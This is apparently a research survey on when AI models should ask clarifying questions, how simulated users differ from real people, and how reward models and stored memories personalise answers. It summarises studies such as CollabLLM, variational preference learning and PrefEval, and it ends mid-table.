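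Whether to ask a question depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. *Act or Clarify? (2026)* proposes that people decide whether to ask by their expected regret, the gap between the best they can do now and what they could do with full information. This regret is 0.5 for the undetermined dog picture. If the picture were a joke for a friend and the right style were worth only 0.1, the regret would fall to 0.05, too little to justify the question, though the uncertainty would be the same. *Value of Information (2026)* applies the idea to an assistant, which asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it and stops when no question's value exceeds that burden.

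*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that makes this calculation during the conversation. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits what they have said. It then drafts possible questions, simulates the answers and estimates how good the final result would be in each case. The calculation includes a penalty for the effort of reading the question and writing the answer, which rises once either gets too long. The assistant asks only if asking looks better than acting at once.

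Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared this method with two that aim to reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions, using GPT-5.4-mini, the other two came close in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated kitchen, where the assistant has to cook in line with preferences such as non-dairy milk, the value-based method satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer with little effort, the value-based assistant asked fewer questions, because acting and waiting for a correction was often just as informative. Because the method looks only one question ahead, it may undervalue a question that mainly helps prepare the next one.

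Extra thinking does not make ordinary models behave the same way. Above a low reasoning setting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues infer that it used the extra reasoning to work on its answer instead of considering whether it needed more information.

### Noisy answers and undecided users

The answer that is right 80% of the time is noisy. The user wants one of the two styles but sometimes misreads the question or presses the wrong button. The payoffs stay the same, and the assistant can get a more reliable answer by asking again. If the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right in about 90% of cases. That improvement would not justify two more questions here, but it might for an expensive print.

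An undecided user may answer just as erratically, but they don't yet have a preferred style that their answers could misreport. The formula assumes that *U*(*y*) is fixed and the assistant doesn't know it, but this user's *U*(*y*) is not yet fixed.

An assistant that treats the erratic answers as noise will conclude that they are worthless and guess, which would be a mistake if the user would firmly choose one of two sketches on seeing them side by side. The assistant could instead use whatever utility the user has at the end of the conversation. But suppose that half of users would have liked its guess, and that a leading question ("Wouldn't a watercolour be lovely?") persuades all of them to want a watercolour and be content with it. The formula would give this question a value of 0.5, the same as one that revealed a settled preference. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has the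 same problem when the human's θ can change.

Repeating the question will not reliably tell the two users apart, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's steady but contradictory students showed.

Some work rules out the undecided user by definition. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) require a clarification to pick out exactly one answer that was already valid for the original question. They give the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They also point out that ambiguity depends on the model, since a model with information about only the later film has no alternative to ask about. This definition works well for facts about films, but it excludes answers that become right because of the conversation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise fix the user's intention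 before the first message.

### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

In practice, an assistant seldom knows the probabilities and payoffs in the formula. M R and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict which questions would pay off, by removing information from complete descriptions and rewarding the model for getting it back. They used detailed descriptions that people had written for photographs, and proceeded as follows:

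1. A language model splits a description into at least 20 separate details. It gives each one an importance between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no check, such as whether the sign in the picture is weathered.
2. The program hides between 1 and 15 details, choosing important ones more often, and a language model turns the remainder into a natural request.
3. The assistant asks as many questions as there are hidden details, without knowing that number. A simulated user with access to the full description answers only what it asks.
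4. The assistant writes a final description, and a judge model checks it for each hidden detail.

One request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It leaves out eight details, including the black horse and buggy on the sign, the blue sky and a tree.

If *H* is the set of hidden details, *w*ᵢ the importance of detail *i*, and *c*ᵢ(*y*) is 1 when the final description *y* contains that detail and 0 otherwise, the recovered share is

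*u*(*y*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ(*y*) / Σ *w*ᵢ, with both sums over *H*.

For training, M R and colleagues set every *w*ᵢ to 1, so the reward is the number of details recovered divided by the number hidden. A detail counts however it is worded, whereas STaR-GATE's reward depends on one particular answer.

The reward comes only at the end of the conversation, but it is related to the value of each question, which is the expected result after the question minus the expected result before it. Adding up these values over a whole conversation cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the final result minus the result expected from the request alone. The result expected from the request alone doesn't depend on how the assistant asks, so a model that learns to raise the final result also learns to raise the total value of its questions, assuming it makes good use of the answers when it writes the description.

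Equal weights leave out part of the original idea, because the horse and buggy, with an importance of 0.9, count no more than the tree, with 0.5. Using the importance scores made almost no difference to the results, but those scores also came from a language model, which rated each detail for the picture in general. The training does not teach the assistant that the table matters more when the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

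M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 290 descriptions and tested it on 78 others. With a simulated user who answered every question, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one 78.2%. When neither model could ask questions, the untrained one recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%. Almost the whole gain therefore came from the trained model's questions and its use of the answers, rather than from better guesses about what a picture might contain.

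Part of what the model learned was to ask broader questions. Its questions were at least 20 words longer on average, and the answers were longer too. M R and colleagues worried that the model might be tricking the simulated user into revealing everything at once, so they had another model audit 667 answers. Only 1% of the hidden details in those answers came up unprompted. But 31% of the answers contained two or more hidden details, and the assistant had usually asked about a topic, such as the background, without naming the property it needed.

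The trained model was less good at deciding when to stop. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it stopped too soon and recovered less than when it had to ask one for each hidden detail. The difference was between 7 and 13 percentage points across the trained models and types of simulated user. One likely reason is that the number of questions was fixed during training, so the model never practised stopping. M R and colleagues also trained a version with an impatient user who might break off at any point, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. This version did no better with impatient users than the one trained with a patient user.

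Zhang and colleagues' method also trains the model to decide whether to ask. It too hides known information, but it rewards individual questions for what the answer reveals immediately and for how well the possible later conversations turn out. After this training, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions about 91% of the vaguest requests and 5% of the complete ones. It was far more discerning than the same model when prompted instead of trained, although the simulated user cooperated fully whenever a question matched something hidden.

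### Testing the questions on people

M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 Prolific participants. Each completed six sessions (456 in total), three with the trained model and three with the untrained one. In each session, the participant saw a photograph and wrote a request for an image that matched it. The assistant asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop at any point. An image generator then produced a single picture from the assistant's final description. Participants knew that a bonus depended on how closely the picture matched the photograph.

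| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Duration | 533.7 seconds | 439.9 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last two rows show how much closer the result came to the original after the questions, as measured by a model that compares the meaning of texts and images. Both gains were about twice as large with the trained assistant, and participants spent less time and answered fewer questions. The advantage was clearest when they answered three to five questions. It was not significant when they answered none or one, which again suggests that the advantage came from the questions.

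This is strong evidence that training on hidden details produces more useful questions, and that the improvement carries over from simulated users to people. Participants wrote their own requests, typically about 74 words long, and stopped when they liked, neither of which the training had included. The time saved suggests that the longer questions did not merely shift work to the user, though M R and colleagues did not measure how tiring the sessions felt. The similarity gains are small in absolute terms, and participants did not rate their satisfaction with the pictures. The trained model was compared only with the same small model before training, so it is unclear how a larger model with a good prompt would have done.

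In simulation, the trained model asked more questions than the untrained one when it could choose, but human participants stopped earlier with the trained model. M R and colleagues suspect participants stopped once they felt they had communicated enough. Participants couldn't revise the picture, so the study couldn't show whether answering questions changed how carefully they would check a result.

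Each participant could also see the photograph throughout the session, so anyone who did not know what was in the background could look. Participants still hedged at times, especially with the untrained model, which asked more narrow questions. One replied, "I think maybe gothic revival". But this participant was unsure how to describe a building on the screen, and the assistant's questions could not change the building. In the formula's terms, *U*(*y*) was fixed before the first question.

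M R and colleagues name this as a limitation and say that uncertain or changing preferences need further experiments. Zhang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a shopper's preferences "may emerge or change during the interaction", but they keep the hidden preferences in their benchmark fixed so that others can reproduce the test.

The trained model's broad questions might work differently for someone designing a poster from scratch. "What should be included in the background" is easy to answer with a photograph to copy. Without one, the user has to invent the background, and may find that stimulating or have no idea what to say. Two contrasting sketches might help them more, but the training, like STaR-GATE's, gave the assistant no reason to offer any.

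## CollabLLM: rewarding whole conversations

In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that can ask a question, write a draft or make a suggestion at any point. Its reward depends on how the conversation turns out. In principle, this favours showing the poster designer two sketches whenever they lead to a better poster. Whether training has this effect depends on the simulated user and the target.

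### Scoring a reply by what follows it

Wu and colleagues score each reply by simulating what could come next:

1. The assistant writes several possible replies to the conversation so far.
2. For each reply, the assistant and a simulated user continue the conversation for up to two more turns. They do this three times, since the conversation could go in different directions.
3. The program scores each resulting conversation for task success, efficiency and engagement, and averages the scores.
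4. Training makes the replies with high averages more probable and those with low averages less probable.

The average in step 3 is the *multiturn-aware reward*:

MR(*m* | *h*, *g*) = E[ *R*(*h*, *m*, *f* | *g*) ].

Here *m* is the reply, *h* the conversation up to that point, *g* the user's goal and *f* the turns that might follow. E is the average over those possible turns. The score for a whole conversation is

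*R* = *S*(*y*, *y*\*) − min(λ*n*, 1) + *e*.

- *S*(*y*, *y*\*) measures task success by comparing the final result *y* with a reference result *y*\*.
- *n* is the length of the conversation in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and λ sets the penalty for length. The penalty cannot exceed 1.
- *e* is a score for engagement between 0 and 1, which a language model assigns.

In one example from the paper, a simulated user requests a Python function that splits a text file into words. The model without CollabLLM training immediately writes code that also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words such as "the", none of which the user requested. The user objects, but the final version still leaves out the common words and fails the tests. CollabLLM first asks how the user wants to split the text and handle errors, and its final code passes every test.

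The following made-up numbers show how the formula would compare the two replies, using the λ of 0.0005 that Wu and colleagues chose for coding:

| Average of three simulated continuations | Code at once | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Penalty for length | −0.60 (1,200 tokens) | −0.40 (800 tokens) |
| Engagement | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Reward | 0.03 | 1.30 |

When Wu and colleagues had a language model rate the helpfulness of each reply by itself, the code scored higher than the question. On task success alone, both replies scored zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher than the code only when the reward included the simulated later turns.

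### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and trained separate versions for writing documents, programming and solving difficult maths problems. In the writing task, the assistant helps a simulated user produce a document, and the score (BLEU) counts the word sequences the document shares with a real article from the website Medium. They compared CollabLLM with the original model and with that model prompted to ask clarifying questions and offer guidance.

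| Assistant | Similarity to article | Code passing tests | Correct maths answers | Interactivity (writing / code / maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 / 22 / 44 |
| Prompted | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 / 34 / 46 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 / 52 / 60 |

The paper's headline figure of 18.5% better task performance is the average relative improvement over the prompted model. The absolute gains are modest. In maths, for instance, CollabLLM solved eight more of the 200 problems. Its conversations were also about 13% shorter.

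The much larger gains in interactivity are harder to interpret. A language model scored interactivity using a rubric that gives top marks only to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", and the training reward already included a similar score for engagement. The gains therefore mainly confirm that the trained model learned what it was rewarded for.

CollabLLM also became less selective about when to ask. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on programming with questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, versus 16% for the original model. But it also failed to answer 28% of the clear questions directly, up from 10%.

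### Results with people

For the user study, Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. They rated the interaction every three turns and the finished document at the end.

Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time participants spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Participants also spent 15.6% less time with it than with the prompted model, which they found repetitive. The satisfaction figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, since 56.9% of participants rated their document "very good" with CollabLLM, compared with 39.3% with the original model. One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you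 never thought of". Another complained that it asked for information they had already given.

These results are stronger evidence than the simulated ones, because real people decided what to write and whether they liked it. However, the instructions made participants rather similar to the simulated user. Before using the assistant, they had to answer at least six planning questions. Someone writing a cyberpunk mystery, for example, might describe the detective, the crime and how readers should feel at the end. They were then told to share these notes gradually, so when the assistant asked a question, many participants would already have had an answer that they were holding back.

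Participants could depart from their notes, and the comment about new thoughts suggests that the questions prompted new ideas as well as drawing out old ones. But the study did not compare the notes with the finished documents, so it is unclear how often they changed their plans. Participants also had to complete at least eight exchanges, which would penalise an assistant whose first draft was already good enough.

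### What the simulated user knows

In the writing task, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Its prompt always includes the "goal document", which is the Medium article, and can also include a complete description of what the user wants. The prompt tells the model to make "vague or incomplete demands" early on, as a real user might to save effort. For example, the simulated user should ask for an essay on climate change without mentioning that it must be 500 words long, cover the last decade and include references. If the assistant asks for details, the simulated user should provide them.

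This makes questions look productive because the simulated user has the missing information, withholds it on instruction and gives it when asked. Each answer can then bring the draft closer to the article, which raises the task score. Like STaR-GATE's training, this suits real users with a hidden intention. It also suits programming tasks where tests define what the code must do.

For someone who is still deciding what to write, the task score has the same weakness as STaR-GATE's reward. If a real user loves the assistant's suggestion to open with a story about a flooded village, the suggestion will probably still lower the score unless the Medium article opens similarly. The engagement score might make up for this, but the language model that judges the conversation cannot tell whether the user has discovered something they care about. Wu and colleagues cite users with "an imprecise understanding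 of their own needs" as one reason for the project, yet their simulated user has a finished article from the start. DiscoverLLM later tested CollabLLM on simulated users who discover their intentions along the way.

### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users also talk differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. People and simulators received the same instructions and dealt with the same AI agent, GPT-5.2. Three people did each task, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

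Some of the largest differences involved GPT-4o and UserLM-8b, a model from *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) that learned to simulate users by training on real people's messages to chatbots.

| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Details such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
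| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8b) |
| Messages expressing certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8b) |
| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

Simulated customers often give a full name, email address, order number and date in a single message, whereas a real customer might just say that they need help with a return under the name Sarah. When something goes wrong, people complain, while simulators tend to politely try another approach.

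The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". However, simulation could either understate or overstate the value of clarifying questions. A simulated user who volunteers every detail makes questions unnecessary, while one who holds details back and then answers in full, like CollabLLM's, makes them look more useful than they are.

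GPT-5.1 also rated the agent's conversations as far more human-like than participants did, and overestimated how willing participants were to use the agent again. This is a reason to be cautious about CollabLLM's engagement score, which also comes from a language model. The benchmark's automatic check of outcomes had problems too. Participants thought 70.6% of the conversations that failed it were successful, although some of the benchmark's tasks contain known errors.

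The study is limited because participants were acting out goals that somebody else had written, and the researchers identified politeness and uncertainty from lists of words. Zhou and colleagues also tried giving a GPT-5-mini simulator a persona based on their findings. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

More recent models can still react for the wrong reasons when they simulate users. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined 1,777 real conversations in which a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A GPT-6 model playing the same users pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its objections depended mostly on whether the chatbot was factually right.

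In one conversation, the user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulated user explained what was wrong with it, although it was supposed to be playing the person who held that view. Another GPT model and two Claude models adjusted their pushback more as humans do, but all three pushed back too often. Language models did the labelling throughout, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

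### Training with a more realistic user

A simulator's errors can add up over a conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on how far an assistant's total reward with a simulated user can differ from its reward with real users. For a conversation of *H* turns, the difference is at most

*R*max · (*H*δ₀ + (*H* − 1)δ₁ + … + δ at the last turn),

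where *R*max is the largest reward possible in one turn, and each δ measures how much the simulated user's response at that turn differs from a real user's. Early errors have the greatest weight because they affect everything that follows. If δ is the same at every turn, the sum is 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten. This is a worst case, and the real difference may be much smaller.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences directly by training copies of one small assistant and changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model following CollabLLM's own instructions for playing a user. Another was the same model, trained further on messages people sent to ChatGPT. Two judge models scored each conversation for helpfulness, and these scores were the reward.

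The researchers then recruited 283 people to do the kinds of writing tasks that Wu and colleagues had used. Participants saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the one they preferred, and continued from there for at least five turns.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with role-player vs untrained | 50.6% |
| Trained with human-like simulator vs untrained | 58.1% |
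| Trained with human-like simulator vs trained with role-player | 57.3% |

Training with the role-player made no detectable difference to people, even though it raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the role-player simulated the user. The same assistant scored only 72.9 with the human-like simulator. The assistant trained with the human-like simulator scored 88.7 with the role-player and 82.5 with the human-like simulator.

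Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-player. On a benchmark of real user requests, the assistant trained with the basic version beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting each simulated conversation with a real person's message raised this to 59.9%, and adding personas such as an impatient user raised it to 61.3%. Training with the human-like simulator raised it to 68.4%. Using a larger model as the role-player did not significantly improve the result, but using a larger human-like simulator raised it to 75.0%. The human-like simulator's advantage over the basic role-player was greatest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, and was not significant in maths or programming, perhaps because the user's reactions matter most when there is no single correct answer.

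These results seem to conflict with CollabLLM's user study, in which people preferred an assistant that had also learned from a role-player. But CollabLLM's reward compared the result with a reference and penalised length, while Suh and colleagues relied on judges of helpfulness. The two projects also started from different assistants. So a role-player can be useful in training, but a higher score with the same role-player is poor evidence that people will benefit.

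### When simulated users are good enough

The evidence is more favourable for using simulated users to compare finished assistants. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, about half on maths tutoring and half on writing documents. They had GPT-4o play the users and tested whether assistants that people rated highly also received high ratings in the simulated conversations.

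With a basic prompt, the simulated users' messages in the tutoring task averaged about 90 words, compared with 16 for people. Dou and colleagues then gave the simulator a profile of each user, covering habits such as message length, grammar and how the person gives feedback. For the writing task, the profile also included preferences about the document. The average tutoring message fell to 24 words. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 no relationship, agreement between the simulator's ratings and people's rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, while one with a person cost five or six dollars.

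That is good enough for a cheap first comparison of many assistants. It is less reliable for predicting what an individual will think, because the figures are averages over groups of conversations. When two people used the same assistant to write about the same topic, their ratings of the interaction differed 78.5% of the time. In the writing task, people also rated all but two weak assistants about equally, so some of the agreement may come from recognising those two. Ranking existing assistants is also easier than training a new one, because training gives the assistant thousands of opportunities to exploit a simulator's quirks.

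### Realistic speech, complete goals

Making a simulated user sound more human does not change the information it starts with. Suh and colleagues' human-like simulator receives a summary of what the user wants, which a language model writes after reading an entire real conversation. If the person began with a vague idea for a blog post and ended up writing a letter to their sister, the summary may describe the letter. The simulated user then starts with an intention that the real user reached only at the end. The summary is brief and leaves many details open, so this is a milder problem than giving the simulator a finished article. Dou and colleagues' profiles also come from finished conversations, and they include preferences for tone and style that the person may have formed while writing.

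Other attempts at realism also give the simulated user a goal or the answer in advance. Wang and colleagues trained a simulator on real people's messages, partly because ordinary simulators accept bad answers or give away the solution. They still show it the correct answer beforehand and describe it as a "Teacher". *Flipping the Dialogue* gives UserLM-8b an intent to pursue, and counts it as a success that its simulators mention most of the information in that intent. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) takes a numbered list of goals from an existing conversation and has the simulated user follow it.

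Some researchers let the simulated user's intention develop during the conversation. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, by Dai, He and colleagues (2026), a shopper might begin with "I need something to keep him busy" and become more specific after each exchange. But the shopper always ends up wanting the same toy excavator, whatever the assistant suggests. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) starts with a request that has a known answer and builds a conversation that ends with that request. Both designs make the user vaguer at the beginning but keep the target fixed so that a program can score the result.

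When Dai and colleagues checked their simulated shoppers against people, assistants identified the right product at similar rates, 42.0% of the time with the simulator and 40.9% with people. But the people were describing tasks they had already completed, so they knew what they were looking for. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the vaguer starting points with human participants. They also found that changing how the simulated intention develops materially affected the assistants' scores, and they had no human data to establish which version was accurate for shoppers who are still undecided.

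## Personalisation from past choices and stored memories

An assistant can use what a user chose or said before, so that they don't have to answer the same questions again. Researchers do this in two main ways. Some use past choices to adapt the reward model, which scores answers during training. Others leave the models unchanged and keep notes about the user, which a program adds to later requests.

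### One set of scores for everyone

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(*y*) is the score of an answer, the probability that a rater prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

exp(*r*(*y*₁)) / (exp(*r*(*y*₁)) + exp(*r*(*y*₂))).

This equals σ(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)), the probability used in Ouyang and colleagues' training method. An answer that scores 2.2 points higher than another should be preferred 90% of the time.

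The Bradley-Terry model allows for occasional mistakes, but it assumes that all raters share one set of scores. Suppose half of users choose a detailed answer over a concise one 90% of the time, and the other half choose the concise one 90% of the time. Each answer wins half of the pooled comparisons, so both get the same score, which reflects neither group's preference. If the first group makes up 80% of users, the detailed answer wins 74% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Applying that figure to everyone understates the majority's preference for detail and gets the minority's preference backwards.

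With more options, the compromise can be something nobody wants. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) simulated two groups of users who wanted a robot to go to different places in a maze. The pooled reward averaged the two goals, and the robot learned to go to a place that was wrong for both groups.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a model trained on pooled preferences ranks answers by their Borda count if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to each of the others. It measures how often people prefer an answer but does not measure how much the answer matters to them. In the paper's invented example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from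 mostly wealthy students, who prefer answers about topics other than grants for low-income families. The chatbot therefore mentions the grants less, which helps most students slightly and hurts the few who need the money.

### Inferring a user from a few choices

Poddar and colleagues' remedy, variational preference learning, gives each user a hidden variable *z*. This is a list of numbers that stands for whatever makes their tastes differ from other people's. Nobody has to sort users into groups beforehand. Part of the model, the encoder, reads a set *D* of choices by one user and estimates a distribution *q*(*z* | *D*) over the values *z* might have. The score of an answer becomes *r*(*y*, *z*), so the same answer can score well for one user and badly for another. Training maximises

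E[ log *p*(choice | *y*₁, *y*₂, *z*) ] − β · KL( *q*(*z* | *D*) ‖ *p*(*z*) ).

- The first term is high when the inferred *z* helps to predict the user's choices. Here *p* is the Bradley-Terry probability with *r*(*y*, *z*) as the score, and E averages over users, their choices and the likely values of *z*.
- KL measures how far the estimate for this user is from *p*(*z*), a bell curve that serves as the starting assumption about everyone. This discourages the encoder from reading too much into a few choices, and β sets how strongly.

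A new user answers two to eight survey questions. The encoder estimates *z* from the answers, and the reward model needs no further training. In the robot simulations, Poddar and colleagues had the program pick the comparisons that would reveal most about *z*, and the robots performed as well with half as many questions.

These are the shares of choices that the reward models predicted correctly, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019:

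| Simulated users | Pooled model | Variational model |
|---|---|---|
| Two types who disagree about pets | 63.3% | 100% |
| Two types, who value helpfulness or honesty | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Four types, who each value a different quality | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The method can recover groups from choices alone, at least when the groups are real and clearly defined. Poddar and colleagues built the users in the last two rows from existing scores for each quality, so a user who valued honesty chose whichever answer scored higher for honesty. They also removed comparisons on which all users agreed, which is why the pooled model did little better than guessing. The variational model still did better than the pooled one when they reversed a quarter of a new user's survey answers, but the two did equally well when they reversed half, because the answers then carried no information.

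Kim and Kim (2026) had more trouble with the method. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they found that the trained model can ignore *z* and go back to one reward for everyone. To check for this, they created an imaginary user with opposite tastes by reversing all of a real user's choices. In the failed cases, the encoder gave almost the same output for both users. With four types of user and newer base models, the method failed in this way at every setting they tried, and the variational model predicted about 57% of choices correctly, the same as the pooled model. Training the encoder to give opposite users mirror-image values helped to raise this to about 62%.

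Real people were even harder to predict. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on people's choices between chatbot answers. In a dataset focused on values and controversial topics, variational preference learning predicted 58.2% of choices, and an ordinary pooled model of the same size predicted 64.3%. In a second dataset of everyday requests, the figures were 54.9% and 68.3%. The pooled model had the advantage of training on far more data, because it did not need several choices from each person. Still, the results suggest that a lot of data about other people can be more useful than a few choices by the user.

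In Ryan and colleagues' method, a language model guesses the reasons for a user's choices, keeps the guesses that help predict other choices, and summarises them as a written persona. The persona and a few of the user's past choices then go into the prompt of a model that judges new answers. With their largest model, this raised accuracy on everyday requests from 56.7% to 62.0%. The past choices alone did just as well, but the persona alone did worse than no personalisation.

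### An undecided user looks like a noisy one

Suppose such a model assumes that users are of type A or type B, with equal probability, and that each type picks its favourite 90% of the time. A user without a settled taste picks A twice, then B. A type A user would do this with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and a type B user with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The model therefore assigns a 90% probability to the user being type A, as 0.081 is 90% of the sum of the two.

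An undecided user who picks at random would produce this sequence with probability 0.125, which is higher than either. But the model has no category for undecided users, so it must treat the B as a slip. Here is how its beliefs change if it has a third category, with all three equally likely at the start:

| Choices so far | Type A, with two categories | Type A, with three | Undecided, with three |
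|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| A, A | 99% | 76% | 23% |
| A, A, B | 90% | 38% | 58% |

With two categories, each choice of B cancels out one choice of A. Somebody who picked A 51 times and B 50 times would still appear to have a 90% chance of being type A, although no user of either type would plausibly choose that way.

A third category would help but would not fully solve the problem. If only a tenth of users were initially undecided, the model would give a user who chose A, A, B just a 24% probability of being undecided. The category would also include users who are indifferent, and miss people like Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, who contradicted themselves consistently.

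Variational preference learning is more flexible than this example, since *z* can take any value, not just two. If its training data included erratic people, the encoder could learn to recognise them and predict their choices less confidently. But Poddar and colleagues' simulated users all had fixed tastes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a successor that takes more account of uncertainty. It turns each past choice into a bell curve over possible preferences and multiplies the curves. The product of two bell curves is always narrower than either of them, however far apart their centres are, so a choice that contradicts an earlier one can make the system's estimate of the user's preferences more certain.

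### How stored memories reach the model

Memory systems usually keep information about users in a form people can read. The simplest approach puts every earlier conversation into the prompt, which works until the history becomes too long. Other systems store passages from conversations or use a language model to extract short facts, such as "allergic to peanuts". Some also link the facts in a network or record when each was true.

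When the user makes a new request, the program searches the stored memories, either by looking for shared words or by converting the request and the memories into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning and finding the closest matches. It then adds the best few matches to the prompt alongside the request. The language model does not change, so the user can correct a wrong memory by editing or deleting it, which is much harder with a hidden variable.

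A model may not use a preference even when it is in the prompt. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, an early test of this. A user might say that they dislike jazz, talk about other things, and then ask what to do in New Orleans. After ten turns, most models respected the preference in under 10% of cases. Often the models could find the preference but did not apply it. Adding a sentence that told Gemini 1.5 Pro to consider the user's preferences raised its score on restaurant requests from 7% to 91%. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped that model.

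### Recalling a preference without using it

PrefEval could not always show whether a model had lost a preference or failed to apply it. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) therefore tested recall and use separately for each of 1,000 preferences. They fed conversations with invented users into 16 systems. In separate sessions, they then asked a direct question, such as whether the user had any seasonal allergies, and made a request that the preference should affect, such as planning a spring picnic. GPT-5 judged whether the plan took the allergy into account better than a plan written without any memory.

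Each preference appeared in three versions of the conversations. In the first, the user stated it outright. In the second, it came up in passing, for example when the user asked for help polishing an email that mentioned sneezing and meeting at a tea house instead of the park. In the third, the assistant had to infer it from a conversation on a related topic. With the whole history in its prompt, Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 99% of the preferences stated outright, 49% of those mentioned in passing and 80% of those it had to infer.

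Averaged over the three versions, even the best systems acted on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% with the full history in its prompt and 54.6% with Mem0, a system that extracts short facts, so a good memory system can make information easier to use as well as easier to find. Preferences about health and emotional difficulties were the least likely to affect the response, although mistakes about them could do the most harm.

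Feng, Ma and Chersoni examined the 722 cases in which Mem0 had recalled a preference but not used it. Giving the model the right passage from the old conversation fixed 31% of these failures, and then stating the preference outright fixed another 53%. In the remaining 16%, the model ignored the preference even when it was stated outright. So the largest problem was working out what the old conversation implied about the user.

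These figures come from invented users whose preferences each appeared in a single passage, and real histories are messier. The test also included only requests that the preference should affect, so it did not count the error of applying a preference where it is irrelevant. An assistant that brought up everything it knew about the user in every reply could score well.

### Using memories that don't apply

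Over-personalisation means using information about the user where it does not help. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. The paper's benchmark, RPEval, pairs everyday requests with stored preferences. For each pair, the model decides whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the whole response.

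| Correct decision | People | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
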